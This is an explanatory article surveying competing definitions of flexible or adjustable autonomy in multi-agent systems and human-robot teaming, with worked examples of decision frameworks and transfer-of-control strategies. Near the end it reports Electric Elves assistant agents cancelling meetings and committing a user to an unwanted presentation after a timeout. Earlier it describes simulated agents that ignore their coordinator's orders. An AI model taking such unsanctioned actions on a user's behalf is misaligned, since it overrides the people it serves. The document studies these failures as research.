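# Does flexible autonomy have one agreed definition?

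## What flexible autonomy refers to, and why its definition is disputed

A software system or robot has flexible autonomy if how much it decides for itself can change while it works, instead of staying at the level its designer chose. The term appears in research on multi-agent systems (programs that act alongside other programs), robotics, and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). Beyond this shared idea, it has no single agreed definition. Authors who use the term measure different things, and some of them use other names for the same thing.

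Daniela Dybalova (2017) reviewed about twenty lines of research for her doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, and concluded that "there is not a single definition of flexible autonomy." Some of the work she reviewed concerns group decision-making, where an agent can have more or less say among several that must agree on a course of action. The rest concerns the decisions of a single agent. Some of that research looks at the level of abstraction at which the agent makes choices, from single movements through plans up to goals. Other research looks at decision-making control, which is whether the agent or someone else makes a given decision. Dybalova describes these categories in one sentence and does not say which authors belong in each. The categories also overlap somewhat, since a group can share control of a decision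 just as an agent and its user can. She then gives her own definition of flexible autonomy as autonomy that varies with context.

### Agents and autonomy

An agent is a software system or robot that acts in an environment to meet objectives and has some choice over how. Dybalova quotes two definitions that differ on who sets those objectives. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings wrote in 1995 that an agent acts autonomously to meet "its delegated objectives", which means somebody else supplies the goals and the agent can vary only the means. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser wrote in 1997 that it acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", so the goals could vary too.

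Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that flexible autonomy has no standard definition, and they compare how two leading AI companies describe agents. OpenAI calls them "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes completing a task without help. Anthropic emphasizes who controls the method, describing agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, and keep control over how they do the task.

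That is close to an old ambiguity in the word autonomy, which comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) separate two everyday senses of the word. Self-sufficiency is the degree to which something operates without outside help, and their example is a Roomba, a robot that vacuums a room unaided. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, and their example of something with little of it is the Mars rover, which NASA's engineers controlled tightly.

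The two senses can give opposite verdicts on one machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated underwater robots, drew up a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. Johnson and colleagues take a machine at about level 6 and list who does what:

- The person asks for options, and the machine finds them.
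- The person asks for a choice, and the machine selects an action.
- The person approves, and the machine starts the action.
- The person asks what happened, and the machine reports.

This machine is semi-autonomous by its number. It is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it can perform every part of the task work, but it has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, because it does nothing unless the person initiates it.

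Whether a machine counts as autonomous also depends on how the task is defined. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some of the cars could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. These cars seem semi-autonomous, but they become fully autonomous if the task is redefined as following an empty road. Johnson and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a relationship between a machine and a task in a given situation, and that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough.

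Dybalova contrasts two views of autonomy. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone hold that an agent is autonomous only with respect to some action or goal and some other party. Mark d'Inverno and Michael Luck want an absolute notion, defined by the ability to generate one's own goals. For her own purposes, Dybalova defines autonomy as "freedom to select a course of actions". Nine years later, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) still notes a lack of consensus on both agency and autonomy. It treats autonomy as a continuous property with several dimensions, including self-directedness, self-sufficiency and the setting in which people deploy the system.

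### What it means to adjust autonomy

Martin and Barber (2006), in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, wrote that because the field had no agreed definition of an agent's autonomy, it also had little agreement about what adjusting that autonomy means. They found several readings in use. Some researchers let an agent change the high-level goals that it or another agent pursues, along with their priorities. Others adjust control over decisions, which may mean an agent's degree of control, how closely someone supervises it, or its control over delegating and adopting goals. In a third common reading, a person gives an agent more or fewer options for carrying out a fixed goal, or the agent assumes those options itself. That reading grew out of systems such as Mars rovers, oil refinery monitors and software assistants that schedule meetings, which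 designers want to run by themselves most of the time while still allowing people to step in.

The level 6 machine shows how much self-sufficiency and self-directedness can differ. An engineer who equates autonomy with self-sufficiency has none left to add, because the machine already does all the task work. But an engineer who equates it with self-directedness would say that removing the approval step adds a good deal of autonomy, even though it doesn't change what the machine can do.

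Martin and Barber themselves define autonomy as decision-making control. For them, an agent's autonomy with respect to a goal is the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by any other agent, including a person. They record this in a "decision-making framework", which specifies who decides how to pursue a goal and to whom the deciders may assign subtasks.

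Their diagnosis probably explains much of the dispute, but not all of it. Two surveys from 2018, for example, share a definition of autonomy but disagree about the terms for changing it.

### Rival names and three kinds of change

The idea has acquired several names. Johnson and colleagues list flexible autonomy alongside sliding autonomy, adjustable autonomy, adaptive automation and dynamic task allocation. They write that under all five names, the system has to determine what to automate, and to what extent, while it is running. Dybalova treats "flexible autonomy" and "adjustable autonomy" as synonyms.

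*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) divides flexible autonomy into adjustable, adaptive and mixed-initiative autonomy. The survey covers people who work with swarms, which are large groups of robots that coordinate among themselves. Five months later, *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) gave the same division but called the first kind "adaptable". The earlier survey also uses "adaptable" when it discusses mixed-initiative systems. Both surveys have Aya Hussein as lead author and Hussein Abbass as a co-author. Both credit the division to a 2014 review by Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes, and both take autonomy to be the freedom to make decisions.

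Whatever the labels, the division rests on who starts the change:

- In adaptable autonomy the person does. An operator decides that the swarm should have more freedom, or less, and sets it accordingly.
- In adaptive autonomy the system does, on the strength of some indicator such as the operator's workload or the complexity of the task.
- In mixed-initiative autonomy either side can, and the decision draws on both.

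Adaptable, adaptive and mixed-initiative autonomy all respond to the problems of a fixed setting. Hussein and colleagues argue that if designers fix a swarm's autonomy low, the operator carries most of the load. If designers fix it high, the operator has too little to do and loses track of the situation, and may also grow complacent and fail to notice when the automation goes wrong. Adaptable autonomy leaves the person in charge but adds the job of deciding about autonomy, often when the person is busiest. Adaptive autonomy removes that job. Hussein and Abbass cite a study of air traffic control by Brian Hilburn in which changes triggered by workload kept controllers from having too little to do in light traffic and too much in heavy traffic. But the software then has authority over delegation, and a badly timed switch can be inappropriate or just annoying. A mixed-initiative design might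 let the software decide only under hard time limits and otherwise leave the decision to the person. Hussein and Abbass admit that nobody understands well how to combine the two approaches.

Other papers do not keep to these labels. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011), the agent does the adjusting. When several parties, usually including the agent itself, could make a decision, the agent chooses which of them to transfer control to, with no guarantee of when an answer will come or how good it will be. By the definitions in the first 2018 survey, this is adaptive autonomy, not adjustable autonomy. The older, looser usage continues in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which uses "adjustable autonomy" for systems that move themselves along a continuum from full human control to full AI autonomy. Its examples include systems that switch levels according to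 the performance they predict.

In the glossary of *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the National Academies define flexible autonomy as automation whose level can change over time for different functions, "using either adaptive or adaptable approaches". The entry does not mention mixed-initiative change. Hussein and Abbass reserve "automation" for what a swarm is capable of and "autonomy" for the freedom it has, and they warn that performance can drop when freedom exceeds capability. In their terms, the Academies' entry would describe a machine whose abilities change. The Academies presumably mean that the amount of each function the machine performs can change, but the wording is unclear.

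The narrower terms also lack fixed meanings. In *Adapting to the human*, Hauptman, Flathmann and McNeese (2024) searched a decade of human factors research on adaptive autonomy alone, narrowed 245 articles to 60 for close reading, and then presented their own definition.

### Human-agent collectives and the disaster-response case

Dybalova wrote specifically about human-agent collectives, a class of system that Jennings, Moreau and colleagues (2014) introduced in a review article for *Communications of the ACM*. A human-agent collective is a group of people and agents that forms to meet both individual and shared goals, and in which neither side is always in charge. Jennings and colleagues contrast it with earlier systems that fixed authority between people and software in advance. Membership is open, and teams form for a task and then disband. Members may also have their own interests, so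 they need a reason to take part.

Their main illustration is a hypothetical scenario, set after a large natural disaster, that is concrete enough to test a definition on. First responders, aid organisations and local volunteers register what they have and what they are willing to do. A person or an agent proposes a plan, the others amend it, and the agents replan around the amendments until everyone agrees. A team of drones then gets the job of photographing one area, with instructions to work entirely on its own and not to disturb the responders until it has finished.

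The drones then have to manoeuvre in a tight space to get a particular view of a building, and they request human help. In another version, they find something that seems important enough to justify interrupting the responders or sending the pictures to an online crowd for analysis.

Control can also move towards the agents. As the effort grows to hundreds of responders, volunteers and drones, the human coordinators may rely more on agents to make plans and allocate resources. They may take back some of that control when they see the agents misjudge a task, such as a complicated dig, or misjudge people, for instance by overestimating how well tired responders will work.

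Nearly everyone in this literature would call the drone episode flexible autonomy. They would disagree about what flexed.

One disagreement is over whether the autonomy belonged to the single drone in the tight space or to the whole team. *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (2020) uses the phrase "flexible collective autonomy" for a group of robots as a unit, which can make a decision independently unless an operator takes it over. The responders' autonomy may also be at stake. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (2022) treats written procedures as the automation of people, and contrasts flexible autonomy, for people and machines alike, with rigid automation of either.

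The drones gave up one manoeuvre but kept the survey, so an author who judges autonomy by control over movements will record a loss, while one who judges it by control over goals will record no change.

It also matters whom an agent is independent of. The drones became less independent of the responder who helped them, but perhaps no less independent of one another. Martin and Barber count intervention from any source. According to Dybalova, the most common definition of autonomy with respect to a user depends only on whether the agent can choose its action without that user's intervention.

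Then there is how to measure it. The ten-level scale gives a rank, and Martin and Barber look at how decision-making control is distributed. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proposes an index for a whole human-agent collective, which it models as a set of people and a set of k artificial agents in a shared environment, with a network of channels through which one member's output can influence another:

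Λ = (1/k) · Σ A(mᵢ) · η(mᵢ)

Here A(mᵢ) is the autonomy of agent i, and η(mᵢ) is the number of channels leading out of that agent, divided by the largest such number for any artificial agent in the collective. By this measure, a collective's autonomy can change even if no agent's autonomy does. For example, if a collective has two artificial agents, each with an autonomy of 0.8, and one has channels to six members while the other has channels to three, their weighted scores are 0.8 and 0.4, and the index is 0.6. If someone opens three more channels from the second agent, the index rises to 0.8, although neither agent has gained any freedom to decide.

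The last point of dispute is who makes the change. Here the drones started it by asking, so the change is adaptive, or mixed-initiative if the responder was free to refuse. If a responder had noticed the trouble first and taken the controls, the change would have been adaptable, even though the drone would have lost control of the same manoeuvre.

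## Flexible autonomy as a changing share in group decisions

Evans, Anderson and Crysdale's 1992 paper, *Achieving Flexible Autonomy in Multiagent Systems Using Constraints*, uses the example of a simulated repair shop in which some software agents work independently, some take commands, and others fall in between. How autonomous an agent is depends on the lines of authority in the shop, its ties to societies of agents, and the constraints it works under. On this view, an agent's autonomy changes when its relationships with other agents change.

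K. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin, at the University of Texas at Austin, developed a much fuller version of this idea. Part of their case for it comes from contingency theory, a body of research on human organisations dating from the 1960s, which holds that the best way to organise depends on the conditions an organisation faces. Martin and Barber apply this to software. Central control can be faster because nobody has to negotiate, and it works well when agents share many resources, while local control responds better to uncertainty and change. If how well a system works depends so much on who decides, designers have good reason to want a definition of autonomy that includes who decides.

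### How Barber and Martin reach their definition

Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, start from the common definition of agent autonomy as freedom from human intervention, oversight or control, which they say Evans and colleagues, among others, use. This definition suits one program with one user. But in a large system, the user may be far removed from what any particular agent does, and most of the interference may come from other agents. Barber and Martin therefore widen the definition to cover intervention by any other agent, software or human.

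Freedom alone doesn't make an agent autonomous, since a program that did nothing would also be free. Barber and Martin add that autonomous agents pursue goals and act on their own initiative. They therefore define autonomy as an agent's active use of its capabilities to pursue its goals without anyone else's intervention, oversight or control.

No agent meets that standard completely, because others can always intervene somehow. Barber and Martin distinguish three kinds of intervention:

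- Others can change the environment in which the agent works.
- Others can influence the agent's beliefs by giving it information.
- Others can take part in deciding which goals, subgoals or intentions the agent pursues.

In the slides for the paper, Barber, Martin and Graser (2002) call freedom from these interventions environmental isolation, incredulity and self-determination.

One message can have all three effects. When an agent assigns a task to another, the message's arrival changes the recipient's environment, and the recipient comes to believe that the sender wants the task done and acquires a new goal. Barber and Martin would classify the message by its main effect, which is the new goal. They admit this can be difficult if nobody knows how the agent works inside, and they leave a general method to later research.

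Martin and Barber treat control over goals as the primary dimension of autonomy. They argue that authority works through goals, since a coalition leader or an employer can assign a subordinate a job without first convincing them that it needs doing. Any oversight or control that has a practical effect must involve intervening in goals, so they drop the words "oversight" and "control" from the definition. They hold that changes to the environment don't affect autonomy, and that influence over beliefs affects it only indirectly, because an agent still has to interpret what others tell it.

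The claim about beliefs seems the weakest step. Van der Vecht, Dignum and colleagues (2007), in *A Dynamic Coordination Mechanism Using Adjustable Autonomy*, argue that an agent that doesn't control its own beliefs "can hardly be called autonomous". They were criticising other theories, which define levels of autonomy by goals, plans, actions and norms, but the point also seems to apply to Barber and Martin's definition. Suppose a dispatcher can't give orders to a drone but supplies its only map. Leaving a street off the map would keep the drone out of that street about as reliably as forbidding it to go there. The drone interprets the map but has nothing to check it against. A measure based only on control over goals would not capture the dispatcher's influence.

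Autonomy comes in degrees because intervention can be strong or weak. An agent also has many goals, so Barber and Martin give it a separate degree of autonomy for each. Their example is a thermostat, which some people would call autonomous and others would not. It keeps a room within a temperature range by itself, but it does not choose the temperature. Barber and Martin think the disagreement is about which of these goals matters more. Once people have stated the thermostat's autonomy for each goal, they can argue about how much each goal should count.

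With both refinements, Barber and Martin arrive at the definition in the previous section, where an agent's autonomy is how far its decisions about pursuing a goal are free from intervention by others. This definition covers only goals the agent is actively working towards.

The thermostat doesn't fit this definition well. *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* points out that the definition requires an agent that can at least make decisions and represent goals. Martin and Barber also require some commitment to the goal. A thermostat does little or none of this, so the example is more useful for explaining why autonomy should be relative to a goal than for showing which machines the definition covers.

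### Decision-making frameworks

Martin and Barber write a decision-making framework as three sets, (D, G, C). D is the set of agents that make the decisions, G is the set of goals they decide about, and C is the set of agents that must carry out the decisions. Deciding about a goal means creating, selecting and allocating subgoals to achieve it. Each goal can have only one framework at a time, but an agent can take part in several frameworks at once, so it could command others for one goal while obeying orders for another.

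An earlier paper, *Supporting Dynamic Adaptive Autonomy for Agent-based Systems*, uses "level of autonomy" for the type of interaction between an agent and the others in its system. Barber, Goel and colleagues (2000), in *Sensible Agents*, arrange these interactions on a spectrum with three named positions, which the 2006 notation defines precisely:

- A command-driven agent has no part in the decision and obeys orders. It is in C but not in D.
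- An agent in true consensus shares the decision equally with at least one other agent. The members of D and C are the same.
- A locally autonomous agent or a master decides alone, so it is the only member of D. It is locally autonomous if the goal is its own and it is also the only member of C. It is a master if C includes at least one other agent.

A framework limits how agents decide without settling the method. Three equal deciders could vote or negotiate, for example.

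Martin and Barber also separate an agent's commitment to a goal from its agreement to work with others. They imagine a robot in a maze and a second agent that can alter the maze, and both intend to get the robot through. If communication fails, the two can no longer decide together, but each keeps its goal and can carry on alone. In earlier theories of joint intention, the goal and the agreement to cooperate were a single commitment, which ended if the partnership did. Separating them allows an agent's autonomy to change while its goal stays the same.

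The notation is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that four drones, a₁ to a₄, each have one building to photograph, and call these goals g₁ to g₄. If drone a₁ plans its own photographs alone, its framework is:

({a₁}, {g₁}, {a₁})

If all four plan together as equals, the framework is:

({a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄}, {g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄}, {a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄})

van der Vecht and colleagues read Barber and Martin's measure as an agent's share in the group's decision-making. On that reading, drone a₁ has an autonomy of 1 for its own goal when it decides alone, and 1/4 when it is one of four equal deciders. If a₂ becomes the master of all four, a₁ has an autonomy of 0.

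Barber, Martin and Graser draw the spectrum of autonomy from 0 to 1, with consensus in between. If autonomy is a share of the decision, consensus has no fixed place on that spectrum, because two equal deciders have 1/2 each and four have 1/4 each. A label such as "consensus" is therefore only a rough guide to how much autonomy each decider has.

Equal shares are also a simplification. A fuller version of the notation can represent supervisors by giving some deciders more say than others. But Martin and Barber leave veto power and specific sign-off requirements to future work, and those are common in systems where a person has to approve the action that software chooses. Equal votes also don't guarantee equal influence. If three of the four drones run the same software and always vote together, the fourth has a quarter of the votes but never changes the outcome.

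### The radar experiments

Martin and Barber's experiments address the hypotheses that the best arrangement of decision-making differs from situation to situation, and that agents that change their arrangement as the situation changes will do significantly better than agents that keep the same one.

They tested both in a simulation of naval radar. Ships' radars interfere with one another when they operate close together at similar frequencies. According to Barber and colleagues, a person helped by a rule-based system may need hours or days to find the best positions and frequencies for a typical group of ships, but conditions usually change much faster.

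The main experiments had three ships, spaced evenly around a central point. Each ship had its own agent, which controlled the frequency of the ship's radar and aimed to minimise interference. A fourth ship in the centre, which could represent a fishing boat, had a radar half as strong, and no agent controlled it.

How long a decision took depended on the arrangement:

- A locally autonomous agent chose its own frequency and changed it in one processing phase. It sometimes accepted a solution that increased interference by up to 15%, in the hope of finding a better one later.
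- A master chose frequencies for itself and its subordinates, then sent out orders, which took two phases. It accepted only improvements.
- Agents in consensus exchanged proposals and information about their positions, voted, and adopted the winning proposal. This took at least three phases.

Martin and Barber compared five arrangements of the three agents. All three could be locally autonomous, all three could be in consensus, or one could be master of the other two. In the two mixed arrangements, one agent worked alone while the other two were either in consensus or master and subordinate.

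They tried each arrangement in 72 situations. Communication was either working or down, and agents either could or could not sense the positions of other radars. Interference affected either radars in all directions or only those not further south. The ships were at one of nine distances from the centre, and at the greatest distance, no choice of frequencies caused interference.

This made 360 combinations of situation and arrangement, and Martin and Barber ran each one 200 times with different starting conditions. Some starting frequencies made the problem much easier than others, so they compared each arrangement with the average for all five from the same starting frequencies. They also summarised similar experiments with up to eight agents. The table shows how often each arrangement performed best in the smallest and largest systems.

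| Arrangement | Share of situations where it was best, three agents | Share of situations where it was best, eight agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| All locally autonomous | 44% | 31% |
| All in consensus | 13% | 21% |
| One master over all the others | 4% | 6% |
| Master with subordinates, plus locally autonomous agents | 13% | 3% |
| Consensus group, plus a lone agent (three-agent system) or a master with subordinates (eight-agent system) | 0% | 4% |
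| No single best arrangement | 26% | 36% |

The results support the hypothesis that no arrangement is always best. Local autonomy tended to win when communication was down, and consensus did better when it was available. However, the percentages are weak evidence of which arrangement is better in general, because they depend on which situations Martin and Barber included. Communication was down in half of them, which favours agents that can work without messages. In eight of the 72 three-agent situations, the ships were so far apart that every arrangement had to tie.

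To test the other hypothesis, they let the situation change during a run. They generated 20 scenarios, each a sequence of 27 situations lasting 150 time units. At every change, coin tosses determined communication, position sensing and the direction of interference, while the ships moved one step outwards or inwards. The simulation also reset the radar frequencies at random, so the agents had to keep solving new problems.

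The adaptive agents decided whether to change arrangement with a simple formula:

desirability = feasibility × (benefit − cost)

Benefit was the expected improvement in performance. Cost included the messages needed to make the change and a penalty for breaking the existing agreement. Feasibility was 1 if the agents involved could communicate and 0 if not. Agents proposed a new framework, accepted or rejected it, and confirmed the result.

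Martin and Barber compared these agents with five groups that each kept one arrangement throughout, and with a group that switched at random. They included the random group to test whether switching alone helped. Its members shared a random seed so that they would all choose the same arrangement, which would not be practical in a real system. The adaptive agents had less interference than every other group in all 20 scenarios. Martin and Barber report similar results for systems of four to eight agents.

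The adaptive agents had a large advantage, though, because they could look up how well every arrangement had performed in every situation. Van der Vecht and colleagues criticise the experiments because Martin and Barber did not specify how agents should work out the best strategy for themselves. Since the agents already had this information, it would have been surprising if they had chosen badly. The experiment did not find that switching does more harm than good, although it could have, because agents that switch abandon a solution they are still working on and start again.

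Martin and Barber say they did not intend the lookup table for use in real systems, and that a simple set of rules gave similar results in Martin's 2001 dissertation. They also limit their conclusion to systems in which situations change during normal operation, but no faster than agents can respond, and in which the best arrangement varies by a useful margin. A system with a poor negotiation method, for instance, might never benefit from consensus.

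All the agents were software with the same abilities. Martin and Barber left people out on purpose, to show that better performance could justify changing who decides, even without considering safety or trust. In the 2002 slides, the coalitions include people, and a group might reorganise when a person or an agent dies. The radar results therefore support the approach for groups of similar agents but are weak evidence about mixed groups.

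### Agents that control how others influence them

In Martin and Barber's system, an agent needs the agreement of others to set up a shared framework. van der Vecht and colleagues wanted each agent to adjust its autonomy locally instead. Before their agent makes a decision, it applies a set of rules to what it has observed and what others have told it, to determine which information and orders will affect the decision. An agent might normally accept a superior's orders, for example, but have a rule to ignore all messages when it is in danger.

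They tested this with a simulated fire service of one coordinator and four firefighters. Obedient firefighters followed the coordinator's orders. Disobedient ones ignored the coordinator and relied on what they could see. A third kind could adjust, following an order if they had one and otherwise going to a fire they could see.

In the standard scenario, the fires were spread evenly. In another, the coordinator could see only half of the area at a time. In the last, the fires were spread unevenly, so some firefighters could not see any. The table shows how long it took to put out all the fires, so lower numbers are better.

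| Scenario | Obedient | Disobedient | Adjustable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 38.7 | 36.8 | 37.0 |
| Coordinator sees half the area | 66.6 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Fires spread unevenly | 69.8 | 93.8 | 70.2 |

The adjustable firefighters came close to the better of the two fixed groups every time. Unlike the radar agents, they did this without a table of past results. But their rule only helps when an order is missing. If the coordinator had sent a firefighter to the wrong place, the firefighter would have gone there, and none of the scenarios tested this.

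In this experiment, van der Vecht and colleagues still measure autonomy by how much others intervene, so an obedient firefighter has none. *Adjustable Autonomy* (van der Vecht, 2009) instead defines an agent as autonomous if it controls outside influences on its decisions. A firefighter that follows an order because its own rules led it to accept the order can therefore remain autonomous. Van der Vecht takes this position partly so that people can hold such agents responsible for their actions. The thesis also adds a further level of reasoning, at which an agent can choose its attitude to other agents and to its environment.

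### Willingness to help

Requests for help are another kind of outside influence. In *Modelling and Control of the Collaborative Behavior of Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, Frasheri (2020) studies agents that decide their own level of autonomy, and defines changes in autonomy as changes in how agents depend on one another. She takes this idea of dependence from Castelfranchi. For example, a robot that can finish a task alone may later lose so much battery power that it needs help. If it relies on another robot, it is no longer autonomous from that robot for that task.

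Her agents vary in their willingness to give and ask for help. *Towards Collaborative Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström, 2017) reports early simulations in which unselfish populations completed more tasks than selfish ones when the tasks depended little on each other. As dependence increased, agents dropped more tasks and the population became less useful. Agents completed more tasks when they could change their willingness to cooperate along the way.

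The agents' design suggests why too much helping can be harmful. In *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations*, Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström describe agents that permanently abandon their current task when they accept a request for help. Accepting one request can therefore leave another task unfinished. To limit this, an agent becomes less willing to help if it has dropped too many tasks, and more willing if it has completed most of those it attempted.

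That still leaves a helpful agent open to exploitation by agents that ask for help but never give it. So Frasheri and colleagues had each agent track the proportion of its requests for help that others accepted. The agent used this record, for the whole population and for the agent asking, to decide how willing it should be to help. The researchers simulated one helpful agent among unhelpful ones, one unhelpful agent among helpful ones, and an evenly split population. In every case, helpful agents could limit how much they were exploited once they had interacted enough.

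Frasheri's thesis applies the approach to robots that monitor moving targets from several viewpoints, and to mobile sensor networks that need to run longer. It also combines the approach with a central mission planner. The agents deal with local problems among themselves, so they need to request a new plan less often.

Defining autonomy by dependence can give the opposite result from defining it by decision shares. Suppose a robot with a low battery orders a second robot to finish its survey. The first robot is still the sole decider, so it has full autonomy by Barber and Martin's definition. By Frasheri's definition, it is not autonomous from the second robot, because it can't finish the survey without that robot.

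### Power over others and the cost of sharing

The example of the four drones shows why, under Barber and Martin's definition, an agent that commands others need not have more autonomy than one that works alone. The middle column below gives a drone's share in decisions about its own goal. The last column adds up its shares in decisions about all four goals, as a rough measure of power.

| Position of the drone | Share for its own goal | Sum of shares for all four goals |
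|---|---:|---:|
| Locally autonomous | 1 | 1 |
| One of four in consensus | 1/4 | 1 |
| Master of the other three | 1 | 4 |
| Command-driven | 0 | 0 |

A master has the same autonomy as a lone drone, since nobody else helps decide how either of them pursues its own goal. Barber and colleagues therefore put both at the same point on their spectrum and say that an agent there "may or may not give orders". The master also has power over the others, but this power is limited in the 2006 system because any agent can end a framework by telling the other members that it is leaving. The agent needs no permission but incurs a penalty, so the master is more secure when the penalty is higher.

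If autonomy is an agent's share of a decision, sharing the decision always reduces it. Martin and Barber accept this. Every agent in their experiments could work entirely alone, but it could also choose to give up some or all of its control when that would help it perform better.

Under Barber and Martin's definition, a radar agent loses autonomy when it goes from acting alone to joining a consensus of three, though a critic could argue that it hasn't really lost anything. Alone, it has full control over its own frequency, but the interference it suffers also depends on the other radars' frequencies. In the consensus, it has only a third of the say over its own frequency but gains a third of the say over each of the other two, so it may well be better able to achieve its goal. The change still counts as a loss because Barber and Martin treat other radars' transmissions as part of the environment,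 and they don't count changes to the environment as reducing autonomy.

Martin and Barber usefully measured autonomy and performance separately, which let them ask whether agents do better when they give up autonomy. If autonomy included an agent's ability to achieve its goal, better performance would count as more autonomy by definition.

An agent that freely agrees to take orders is a harder case, because it has a say in choosing the framework but not in the decisions that follow. Barber and Martin could treat the choice of framework as a separate goal with its own degree of autonomy, though their experiments measure only how well the radar agents minimise interference. Van der Vecht's test of autonomy is whether the agent controls influences such as orders. Barber and Martin's measure is more useful to a fire chief who needs to know who will choose the next fire to fight. Van der Vecht's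 definition is more relevant to deciding who was responsible when a firefighter goes to the wrong fire, because it takes into account whether the firefighter could have refused the order.

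## Flexible autonomy as the transfer of control between one agent and a person

In much of the research on one agent working with one person, flexible autonomy means that control passes between the two. For example, a drone may ask a responder to steer it through a tight space and then carry on alone. In this sense, an agent is autonomous to the extent that no person intervenes in its work, so its autonomy changes with each transfer of control. *Let Me Take Over* describes this usage in robotics, where "variable autonomy" ranges from complete control by an operator to full autonomy for the robot.

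One way to measure autonomy on this view is by how long a person can leave a robot alone. *Autonomy*, an online overview of human-robot interaction, calls this the robot's neglect tolerance. Neglect tolerance involves only a robot and its user, whereas Barber and Martin's decision shares can involve any number of agents.

Designers who want control to pass between an agent and a person have to settle when the agent should hand over a decision and what it should do if nobody answers. Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe worked out a detailed answer in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2002), after a simpler design had gone wrong in their own office.

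### Why a time limit was not enough

Electric Elves was a system of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a presentation, order lunch and report the user's location. Friday's hardest regular task was judging whether its user would get to a meeting on time. It could ask the user, who usually had a better idea, but frequent questions were a nuisance, and colleagues might be waiting in the meeting room until the user answered.

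The first version learned two sets of rules from each user's past choices. One set predicted what the user would want, and the other predicted whether the user would want Friday to decide alone. If the rules told Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely, and the user's colleagues waited too. The developers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday made the decision itself. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe list four of the failures that followed:

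- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when time ran out.
- A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

Friday's autonomy was already flexible in the sense that control passed to the user and back. But the time limit was the same whether a mistake would be trivial or serious, and Friday didn't account for how small delays would add up.

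### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps for making one decision. Some steps give the decision to a person or an agent, usually for a limited time. Others gain time by changing what the rest of the team expects, for example by postponing a meeting. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. HDA adds a delay, D, before the agent takes over.

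The agent compares strategies by expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. For a strategy of asking a person and then acting alone at time T, the formula is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + R(T) · [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- P(t) is the probability density of the person replying at time t.
- Q_H(t) is the expected quality of the person's decision at time t. It takes account of both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.
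- Q_A(T) is the expected quality of the agent's own decision at time T.
- W(t) is the cost to the team of having no decision until time t.
- R(T) is the probability that the person has not replied by time T.

The first half of the formula covers cases where the person replies in time, and the second half covers the rest. The agent acts at once if T is zero and waits for as long as the person takes if T is infinite.

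A delay makes waiting cheaper, at a price. Suppose the agent postpones the activity at time d, which moves the team v minutes further from its deadline and costs c. The total cost of waiting until a later time t is then:

W(d) + [W(t − v) − W(d − v)] + c

Suppose a drone has to choose between two routes through a damaged street while a rescue team waits for its pictures. A responder who knows the street would make a decision worth 10, and the drone would make one worth 5. At the end of each five-minute period, a responder who hasn't yet answered has a 50% chance of answering. The team's total loss from waiting is 1 at five minutes, 3 at ten, 8 at fifteen and 40 at twenty, after which it stays at 40.

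If the drone asks and gives the responder ten minutes, there is a 50% chance of an answer at five minutes, worth 10 − 1 = 9, and a 25% chance of an answer at ten minutes, worth 10 − 3 = 7. In the other 25% of cases, the drone decides for itself at ten minutes, which is worth 5 − 3 = 2. The expected utility is 0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.75.

| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---:|
| Act at once | 5.00 |
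| Ask, then act alone after 5 minutes | 6.50 |
| Ask, then act alone after 10 minutes | 6.75 |
| Ask, then act alone after 15 minutes | 6.13 |
| Ask, and wait as long as it takes | 2.75 |
| Ask, announce a delay at 5 minutes, then act alone after 15 minutes | 7.13 |

Asking first and then acting alone works better than either extreme. In the last row, the drone has no answer after five minutes, so it tells the team that the pictures will be five minutes late, which carries a penalty of 0.5. The message reduces the penalty for waiting from 3 to 2.5 at ten minutes and from 8 to 4.5 at fifteen, so the drone can usefully give the responder longer to answer.

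The drone should take the decision back because the loss from waiting grows at an increasing rate. If it grew at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stayed the same, the case for waiting would be equally strong at every moment, so an agent that was right to ask would be right to keep waiting. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe prove more generally that the agent should eventually take control back if, at some moment, the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over its own.

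They also find that delays are most useful when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. Extra time doesn't help if the person almost certainly won't answer, and the agent doesn't need it if they are about to. No single strategy or number of delays is best in all situations.

### Electric Elves in daily use

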